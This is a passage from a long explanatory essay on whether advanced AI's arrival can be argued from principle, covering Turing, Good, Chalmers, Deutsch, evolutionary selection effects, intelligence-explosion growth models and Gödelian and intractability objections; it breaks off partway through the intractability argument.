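# Can the Arrival of Advanced AI Be Argued from Reasoning Alone, Without Benchmark Evidence?

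## The question, and what counts as reasoning and as evidence

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Most of the literature uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for something close to this, though definitions vary. Around 1950, when a computer filled a room and did little besides arithmetic, mathematicians were already arguing about whether anyone could build such a machine, and when. People have since answered in two ways. Some reason from general facts, above all the existence of human brains. Others look at how well current AI systems do on tests and how quickly the scores rise.

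Some people argue that advanced AI is coming because brains do intellectual work and brains are physical, so engineers will eventually build a physical thing that does the same. Others ask for evidence from today's systems and usually hear none. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, presents the first view in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), in an imagined conversation set in 1988. The argument is that people keep working on the problem and making slow progress, and it must be solvable because brains solve it, so one day people will solve it. He grants that logic doesn't guarantee any of this and calls it only "the way to bet". He adds that almost nobody gets the date right.

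The second person also has plenty of company. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, observe that each new language model arrives with a table of test scores, and that many people read the steady climb as a sign of general intelligence approaching. (They think these people are mistaken.)

### Three claims that sound like one

"Advanced AI is coming" can mean that it is possible, that people will probably build it eventually, or that they will build it by a stated date such as 2035. If someone builds it by 2035, then someone builds it eventually, and if anyone ever builds it, it was possible. So the probabilities can only shrink on the way from "possible" to "by 2035":

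P(by 2035) = P(possible) × P(eventually, if possible) × P(by 2035, if eventually)

In an invented example, a person who puts these three factors at 95%, 90% and 30% ends up with about 26% for arrival by 2035. She can consistently be nearly sure that advanced AI is possible, expect people to build it, and doubt that it will arrive by 2035.

MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) quotes a 2009 debate between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky found it obvious that people would build an AI smart enough to improve itself within one to ten decades. Aaronson saw no reason in principle why machines far smarter than people "couldn't eventually come to pass", but thought a few thousand years was a more reasonable guess. Their estimates differed by a factor of perhaps a hundred, and no argument about brains and physics could have settled the difference, since both men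 already accepted that such machines were possible.

"Possible" can mean that the laws of physics allow such a machine, or that people could build one. Landgrebe and Smith deny the second. They argue that nobody can ever obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions for a brain's dynamics, though they hold that the mind is entirely material and do not claim that those dynamics would be uncomputable once known. Pointing out that brains exist therefore doesn't answer their argument.

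Surveys can blur the claims too. At a 2006 conference, 41% of respondents answered "Never" when the organisers asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. MIRI's article suggests that some of them may have had consciousness in mind, and would have answered differently about machines replacing people in almost all jobs. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, does better by asking separately about possibility in principle, to which the median answer was a 90% probability. But it asked whether computer systems could have subjective experience, not whether they could do a skilled person's work. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature* by four academics at the University of California San Diego, cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of leading researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely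 or very unlikely to yield AGI. A researcher could hold that view and still expect AGI within twenty years by some other route.

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive is called a timeline. A useful one gives a probability for each date, though people often shorten it to the median, the date by which the forecaster sees an even chance of arrival. A group's median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, assuming no global catastrophe. MIRI reports that the medians were 2028, 2050 and 2150. These exclude five respondents who leaned towards "never", so the 2050 median covers only people who already accepted that human-level AI would arrive. Enthusiasts were also over-represented at the conference.

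A timeline also needs a definition of what is arriving. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), complains that the report gives no definition by which anyone could mark that prediction right or wrong. Lee contrasts it with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which defines AGI as AI that outdoes the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median date from its panel, which includes AI experts and people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, was 2050.

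The San Diego four think AGI is already here. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes their standard as broad competence across many fields, with real depth in them, of the sort an individual person has. They argue that nobody expects one person to master everything, so nobody should expect it of a machine. This standard is easier to meet than doing nearly all intellectual work at the level of skilled people, so someone could agree with both them and the 2050 median.

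### Three grades of support

Logic and mathematics are the most secure support these claims can have, but also the narrowest. A theorem holds whatever the world is like, so by itself it can't establish that brains exist or that anyone will pay for a large computer. Theorems mostly supply conditional claims, such as that if a machine has certain properties, it can do a certain task.

General background knowledge supplies the premises in the "if" clause, including what biologists know about neurons, what physicists know about matter, and what historians know about how inventions came about. Most of this knowledge is very well established, but it is still empirical. For example, the premise that brains do intellectual work is an extremely safe observation.

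The most common way to measure current AI systems is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. SWE-bench, for example, consists of 2,294 software problems from real open-source projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Other measurements, such as the "time horizon" from the research organisation METR, track the length of tasks that a system can complete.

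When people in this debate say "reasoning alone", they nearly always mean mathematics and background knowledge, without measurements. Such an argument is an argument from principle. The boundary isn't perfectly clean, since Yudkowsky's 1988 speaker mentions slow progress in AI research, which is a vague report about the field. The distinction is still workable, and critics draw it too. Landgrebe and Smith divide their opponents' arguments into theoretical ones, from physics and mathematics, and empirical ones, from benchmarks, and answer the two separately.

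### Turing and Good

The early literature shows what arguments from principle look like when there is nothing else to rely on. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well at this game, so he considered the performance of the computers available in 1950 irrelevant. Alongside this claim of possibility, he forecast that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

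Turing drew mathematical support from universality, the result that one digital computer, with enough storage and speed and the right programme, can mimic any machine that moves in jumps between definite states. This doesn't show that a computer can mimic a brain, which Turing did not believe to be such a machine. For the rest he relied on rough background estimates. Guesses at the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He inclined to the low end and thought that most of it held visual impressions, so 10⁹ should be enough for conversation. The working parts of a computer were already about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Turing could write about a thousand digits of programme a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might finish the programming, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket" (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10⁹). He preferred the idea of building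 a simple machine and teaching it like a child.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. In March 2025, researchers in San Diego reported such an experiment. According to Johnson, interrogators took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. That rate is well above the mark Turing set, and the result came a quarter of a century after his date.

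In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This is a much higher standard than advanced AI. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument relies almost entirely on the definition, though it also assumes that there are always better designs left to find. It concerns what would happen after someone built the first such machine, not whether anyone would build one. Good thought it "more probable than not" that one would be built in the twentieth century, and labelled this as his opinion.

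Three years earlier, Good (1962) had been more specific. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that evolution took billions of years to produce the ancestors of the human baby and only about a million to produce its human form. The hard part should therefore be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more but need little that was new. He guessed the date as 1978 without giving a calculation, though he justified his cost estimate by the ten thousand million neurons in the human cortex.

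In the same essay, Good wrote that most scientists around 1950 had used "primitive scientific induction" to deny that intelligent machines were feasible. The computers they knew did only what their programmers told them, so they concluded that computers always would. This argument from current systems led to the wrong conclusion. By 1962 Good could reply with evidence of the same kind, citing programs that played draughts and proved theorems in geometry.

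### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

Good also held that every practical inference should take account of two things, how probable a claim was beforehand and how strongly the new evidence bears on it. Bayes' rule says how to combine them. The probability before the evidence is the prior. Odds are the same information in another form, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

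posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her neighbours have gone on holiday. That evening their house is dark. If they are away, the house will be dark nine nights in ten. If they are at home, it will be dark three nights in ten, because they sometimes go out or turn in early. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability rises to about 43%. A second dark night should multiply the odds by less than 3, since people who turn in early on Monday probably do so on Tuesday.

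I. J. Good preferred the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which he called the weight of evidence, because it can be added to the logarithm of the prior odds.

The same factor of 3 would raise someone's confidence from 99% to only 99.7%. This is one reason why people who are already sure that advanced AI is possible can seem bored by evidence that others find exciting. Their confidence that it is possible can barely rise, though they may still change their minds a lot about when it will arrive. A prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. According to an article in Gizmodo, Good, who did not believe in God, gave God's existence a small positive probability so that evidence could in principle change his mind.

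Even people who wait for the data have a prior. Anyone who plans for 2050 as though human-level AI will be absent has already taken a view. Bostrom argues in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite.

Arguments from principle mostly shape the prior, and benchmark results update it through the likelihood ratio. Estimating that ratio also takes reasoning, because someone has to judge how probable such a score would be if advanced AI were still far off.

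A forecaster's probabilities deserve trust if they are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the events the forecaster calls 70% likely happen. Advanced AI will arrive at most once, so people check calibration on questions that are more numerous and resolve sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress and found that most groups had expected slower progress.

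### AI in December 2026, and the parties

AI systems can now do some things that hardly any person can. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof ran to roughly 17 million lines of code, and organisations behind Lean, the language whose software checks each step, endorsed it the next day. For more ordinary work such as software engineering, even Landgrebe and Smith call language models very effective, provided that people review the output carefully.

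The parties still disagree widely. The San Diego authors say that AGI has arrived. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could come as soon as 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a fast intelligence explosion. In a debate with him on the Limitless Podcast, the Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan argued that AI is powerful but controllable, and will reshape society slowly. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, are sure that smarter-than-human AI is coming but decline to name a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has a median forecast of 2050, and Landgrebe and Smith say never. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, found that all of them had shortened their estimates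 in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable, so it offers little help to a reader who hopes to defer to the experts.

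## Arguments from principle that advanced AI is possible

The existence of brains shows that physical systems can do intellectual work, but it doesn't show that people could build such a system. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the extra steps needed to reach that conclusion as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is wrong.

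### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. Advanced AI falls somewhere between his AI and his AI+. He has three premises:

1. Equivalence: AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
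2. Extension: if AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: if AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

If all three are true, AI++ will exist "before too long", again absent defeaters.

Chalmers defines his phrases about time very loosely. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He wanted a more cautious claim than the ones already in circulation, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2030. His own guesses, which don't follow from the premises, were more specific. In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half. He thought that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close to doing so.

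A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban, or a general reluctance to go ahead. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the defeater clause excuses anything that might get in the way, and that Chalmers would not define his terms. The published paper answers both complaints. In it, Chalmers defines AI, AI+ and AI++, and points out that if "defeater" meant anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be nearly trivial.

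Even with the narrower definition, the clause excludes many possibilities. Someone who accepts every premise but sees a 30% chance that war or prohibition will permanently stop the work should give advanced AI at most a 70% chance of ever arriving. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. At the West Point military academy, he raised the possibility of a government ban, and the consensus was that the United States wouldn't try one for fear that a foreign power would develop advanced AI first. He also admits that the line between a defeater and a missing capacity is blurry. If copying a brain cost more than the world could afford, it wouldn't be obvious whether people lacked only the money or the capacity itself.

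### Copying a brain

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. He then claims that people will be able to emulate this machine, simulating its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. Such an emulation would be AI, so he concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

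Chalmers thinks the most serious challenge to the starting claim is a strong form of dualism, in which something nonphysical that nobody can emulate steers the brain. He finds little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter closed. Arguments from Gödel's theorem about what computers can do worry him less, because his argument doesn't require AI to be a computer in the ordinary sense. John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Behaviour is also the right measure for advanced AI, which is defined by the work it can do.

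The claim that people will be able to emulate the brain is much weaker. Chalmers gives two reasons for it. First, a simulation of the brain's microphysics could be as close as anyone likes. This shows only that an emulation could exist, not that anyone could collect the data or afford the computer. Second, biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating such systems, with no apparent limit. That extrapolation is reasonable, but Landgrebe and Smith reject it. MIRI noted in 2013 that researchers had no proof of concept even for *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons.

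### Universality and the missing idea

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, thinks the laws of physics imply that AGI "must be possible". His essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form, relies on the universality of computation, the principle that some program on a general-purpose computer can, given enough time and memory, emulate the behavior of any physical object in as much detail as anyone wants. Since a brain is a physical object, he reasons, some program can do what a brain does.

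Deutsch's version of Turing's universality result covers every physical object, including brains, which Turing's did not. In a passage from the full essay, quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he writes that this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. The proof assumes quantum theory, so it wouldn't apply to brains if they used some physics beyond it, but Deutsch finds that idea implausible.

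A proof that a program exists doesn't tell anyone what the program is. The theorem also sets no limit on time or memory, so it doesn't rule out that an atom-by-atom emulation would outlast the universe. Deutsch therefore saw no conflict between being certain that AGI was possible and judging, in 2012, that six decades of work had made no progress towards it. He thinks the distinctive human ability is creating new explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses, an account he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He argues that until someone understands this ability well enough to program it, work on other kinds of software is work in a different field. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He also called AGI very hard but inevitable, and inevitability is a much stronger claim than universality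 can support.

Deutsch offers one reason to think that the missing idea is small. People have the ability and apes don't, so the information behind it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A single idea might therefore be enough, though "it will have to be one of the best ideas ever". This argument is weaker than it looks, because the DNA differences show how little evolution had to add to an ape's brain, which engineers don't have as a starting point.

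### Exploratory engineering

People can sometimes show that a device is possible long before anyone can build it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who proposed building machines out of individual molecules, called this exploratory engineering. An engineer uses only well-established physics to design something that present tools can't make, then calculates its performance with generous safety margins. The design can be crude because its purpose is to show that something at least this good could exist, not to predict what people will eventually build.

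Rockets are a good historical case. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for a rocket's gain in speed:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s, and a low orbit requires about 7.9 km/s. If we ignore air resistance and gravity during the climb, the rocket's starting mass must be about 5.8 times its final mass, so a little over four fifths of the starting mass has to be fuel. That is difficult but clearly possible, and stacking rockets in stages makes it easier. Anyone who trusted the physics could have known from the rocket equation that spaceflight was possible, but not that the first satellite would reach orbit in 1957.

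Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard applied the idea to AI in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They suggested learning about future machines from mathematical models of ideal agents, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which chooses the best action by weighing every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. AIXI fits the method less well than the rocket does, because it would need infinite computing power and so could never be built. Studying it can show how an extremely capable agent would behave, but not that such an agent could exist. Brain emulation is closer to Tsiolkovsky's case, since it starts from a working object and requires only better scanners and bigger computers. But nobody knows how much of a brain's detail an emulation has to include, which makes it hard to calculate the requirements with reliable safety margins.

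### What evolution's success shows

Chalmers has a second argument for the equivalence premise. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had demonstrated before people managed it. The argument depends not only on the existence of brains but also on the assumption that evolution's success is a sign that the problem isn't terribly hard.

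Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a flaw in inferring from human evolution that intelligence is easy to evolve. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every intelligent observer will find that it evolved on their own planet. Similarly, asking only lottery winners whether they won tells you nothing about the odds of winning. So, at least on one way of reasoning, our observation that humans evolved is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1) and doesn't change the odds that intelligence is easy rather than hard to evolve.

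Philosophers disagree about that way of reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of rooms 1 to 10. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now a hundred times likelier than tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. This favours tails by a hundred to one before you look at the room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

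The Self-Indication Assumption favours, by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be that many times more observers like us. Almost no evidence from biology could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will find it objectionable to learn so much about the world from so little. The assumption also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

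Readers who prefer the Self-Sampling Assumption have to look in the evolutionary record for events that the selection effect doesn't guarantee. Observers will always find that each necessary innovation happened once among their own ancestors, but not necessarily that it happened again in other lineages. Biologists call such repeats convergent evolution. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately. Crows and ravens split from the human line about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The path from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore can't depend on extreme luck.

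This answers only part of the objection. Octopuses and humans both inherited nervous systems from that worm, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, so their evolution could have been the lucky step. A crow's brain might also work in a way that can't scale up, much as a chess program can't grow into a general intelligence. And no other species has reached the human level, though this may mean little, since the first species to get there tends to take over the niche and wipe out its rivals.

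The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce. An innovation is a hard step if its expected waiting time is longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth's habitable period is roughly 5.5 billion years, with about 1.1 billion left, so among planets like ours that produce intelligence, the share that produce it this early is about (4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ. This share is 21% for seven hard steps and about 1% for twenty. Human evolution therefore probably involved only a few hard steps, and under the same model, at most one likely occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged.

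But the calculation limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would also fit the record. The physicist Brandon Carter even used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. We have no obvious reason to expect that intelligence typically takes about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it typically took much less time, humans would probably have appeared much earlier, so it probably takes much longer.

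Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without destroying it, which seems fair. The argument also requires human engineers to be at least roughly as good at the search as evolution was, and the fact that evolution produced intelligence doesn't establish that. Replaying evolution on a computer would not avoid this requirement, because by their estimates even another century of Moore's law would not provide nearly enough computing power. The selection effect does not weaken the brain-copying argument, because even if intelligence had evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, people there would still have working brains that they could try to copy.

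### From human-level AI to runaway growth

Chalmers supports the extension premise by arguing that people will build AI with an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation isn't, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. There is the clearest case that brain emulation could produce AI, but it is the method least suited to producing more intelligent systems after that. Chalmers expects, though, that emulated researchers would soon help to find a better method.

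The amplification premise restates Good's intelligence explosion as a mathematical induction. If each system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least a fixed proportion, the sequence eventually passes any level. With steady gains of 10%, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is better at designing intelligent systems in at least the same proportion. Chalmers says this thesis is the most promising place to attack the argument. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

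In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect explosive growth afterwards. He disputes Chalmers's evidence for proportionality, which was that a small difference in design ability separated Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer.

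He also gives general reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and only a huge increase in spending kept Moore's law going. Bottlenecks also limit growth, since speeding up nine tenths of an algorithm, however much, makes the whole thing at most ten times faster. Materials, energy and the size of atoms set physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. He argues that a claim this extraordinary needs far better evidence than its defenders have offered.

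Some of these points are less damaging than they sound. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument works on some scales of intelligence and fails on others. His argument also requires growth to continue only for enough generations to reach AI++. As for the limits of nature, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that some things are too chaotic for anyone to predict, but finds no sign that people are close to the limit. In one forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead.

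The objection about ideas deserves a more exact answer, and economists' growth models supply one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard version. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, *L* the amount of research labour, and δ a constant:

growth of *A* per unit of time = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. But if AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, labour rises in proportion to *A*, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5 (invented values), each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling cuts it by about 13%. Growth can therefore accelerate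 even as ideas get harder to find, provided that λ is larger than β.

Whether it is larger has to be measured. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews the data on software research and reports that the returns may be high enough for runaway growth, though the evidence is not conclusive. Thorstad's bottlenecks also appear in the newer models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if researchers need computing power for experiments and can't replace it with more thinking, the process dies out however many AI researchers there are. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the constraint is the slower of two changes, the growth in effective computing power or the decline in the share of research tasks that only humans can do.

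Ord is more cautious than most modellers. He points out that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time to build each generation shrinks towards zero, and training runs and experiments take time. Growth could still be faster than exponential. He also notes that *A* measures efficiency, so these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of self-improving AI systems, makes a modern version of Thorstad's point about Turing when it argues that even measured gains over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration.

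Thorstad is right that the proportionality thesis lacks good support, but his objections don't refute it. Reasoning from general principles probably can't settle whether the thesis is true, because that depends on the sizes of λ, β and the bottlenecks.

### Which claims the arguments support

The existence of brains, Deutsch's universality and exploratory engineering all support the claim that advanced AI is possible. The first two support the claim that physics allows such a machine. Exploratory engineering could show that people could build one, but only with a design detailed enough for the calculation, and nobody has such a design for a mind.

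Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution are about whether people will eventually build advanced AI. They make this likely for someone who accepts his premises, but that person still has to lower the probability to allow for wars, bans and loss of interest, using evidence from history and politics. Convergent evolution adds moderate support by ruling out some of the ways the problem might have been absurdly hard.

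None of the arguments supports a date such as 2035. Scott Aaronson, who guessed that advanced AI would take a few thousand years, could accept nearly everything Chalmers says and object only to "before long". Thorstad's critique mostly concerns what happens after human-level AI, so it gives no direct reason to doubt that advanced AI is possible or will eventually arrive. It does matter for early forecasts that rely on AI speeding up AI research. Chalmers observed that self-improvement could in principle start below the human level, but a forecaster who relies on this must assume that the returns to research hold up even long before advanced AI exists.

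## Arguments from principle that machines or language models will fall short

Other arguments from principle reach the opposite conclusion. Some would rule out any computer, while others apply only to language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts these arguments by the supposed obstacle. A sceptic may hold that no computer can use language as people do, that a computer could but would take impossibly long, that no program could learn to do so from a feasible amount of data, that language models in particular lack the capacity, or that using language isn't computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of these arguments are about learning from data, even when they seem stronger.

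### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any such system that covers basic arithmetic and never contradicts itself leaves some true statements unproved. For any such system F, he showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F proved G, it would contradict itself. A consistent F therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

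The philosopher J. R. Lucas (in 1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (in 1989 and 1994) concluded that human mathematical insight goes beyond any algorithm. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the computational theory of mind, still counts this among the serious challenges to that theory. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If a mathematician's mind is a machine, the arithmetic she can establish consists of the theorems of some formal system F.
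2. F is consistent, so it can't prove its own sentence G.
3. She can see that G is true.

So her mind isn't F, and the same reasoning applies to every other machine.

The third premise is the weak one. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional itself. To assert G outright, she has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to describe all of her mathematical ability, so it would presumably be enormous, and she has no obvious way to check its consistency. Mathematicians can see that G is true for small, familiar systems, but a machine with a few more axioms can prove G for those systems too.

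Turing had answered the argument eleven years before Lucas made it. He granted that every particular machine has questions it can't answer correctly, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. People often give wrong answers too. And a person who answers a question that one machine can't has outdone only that machine, since another may be able to answer it.

As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, but not a kind that an ordinary computer can carry out. Such thinking would require physics beyond quantum theory as we know it, which Penrose accepted and which Deutsch's universality proof leaves open as an exception. Even then, engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same physics.

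No later system has refuted the Gödelian argument, and none could, because whatever a computer proves, it proves within some formal system that has its own unprovable sentence G. But the argument has little bearing on advanced AI, which only has to do people's work. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in exactly the kind of system Gödel described, and the sentences that the system can't prove didn't prevent that proof.

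### Systems too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith also call AGI "mathematically impossible", but for a different reason. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that are not ergodic. In an ergodic system, such as repeated throws of a die, a long enough record of the past gives the same averages as a survey of all the states the system could be in, so old data remain a good guide. In their view, a language or a friendship keeps moving into states that nobody has recorded, so a model fitted to the record will eventually fail.

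Plausibly, nobody will ever write down an exact model of a human being. But the argument also assumes that a machine needs such a model to do a person's work. People don't have one either, and they get by in the same unpredictable surroundings with rough expectations, frequent mistakes and corrections. The argument would also have to cover mathematical techniques that nobody has invented yet, and a list of the failings of present ones can't do that. Current AI systems give no reason to think an exact model is possible, but they make the need for one look doubtful, since they already do a good deal of skilled work without anyone having supplied the equations.

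### The intractability proof

In machine learning, an engineer supplies examples and an algorithm searches for a program that fits them, so nobody has to write down equations. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious argument against this approach. It offers a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is infeasible.

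They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviour, and can use any learning method, present or future. The target is very low. A situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia needs a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, such that

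P(A(*s*) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that mustn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. She doesn't have to succeed on every try. Van Rooij and her co-authors claim that the task is nonetheless intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. If it grew as 2ⁿ, for example, a situation 100 digits long would take about 10³⁰ steps.

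The proof links Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples (*x*, *y*), where *y* is 0 or 1, and a promise that either some small, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable, given assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

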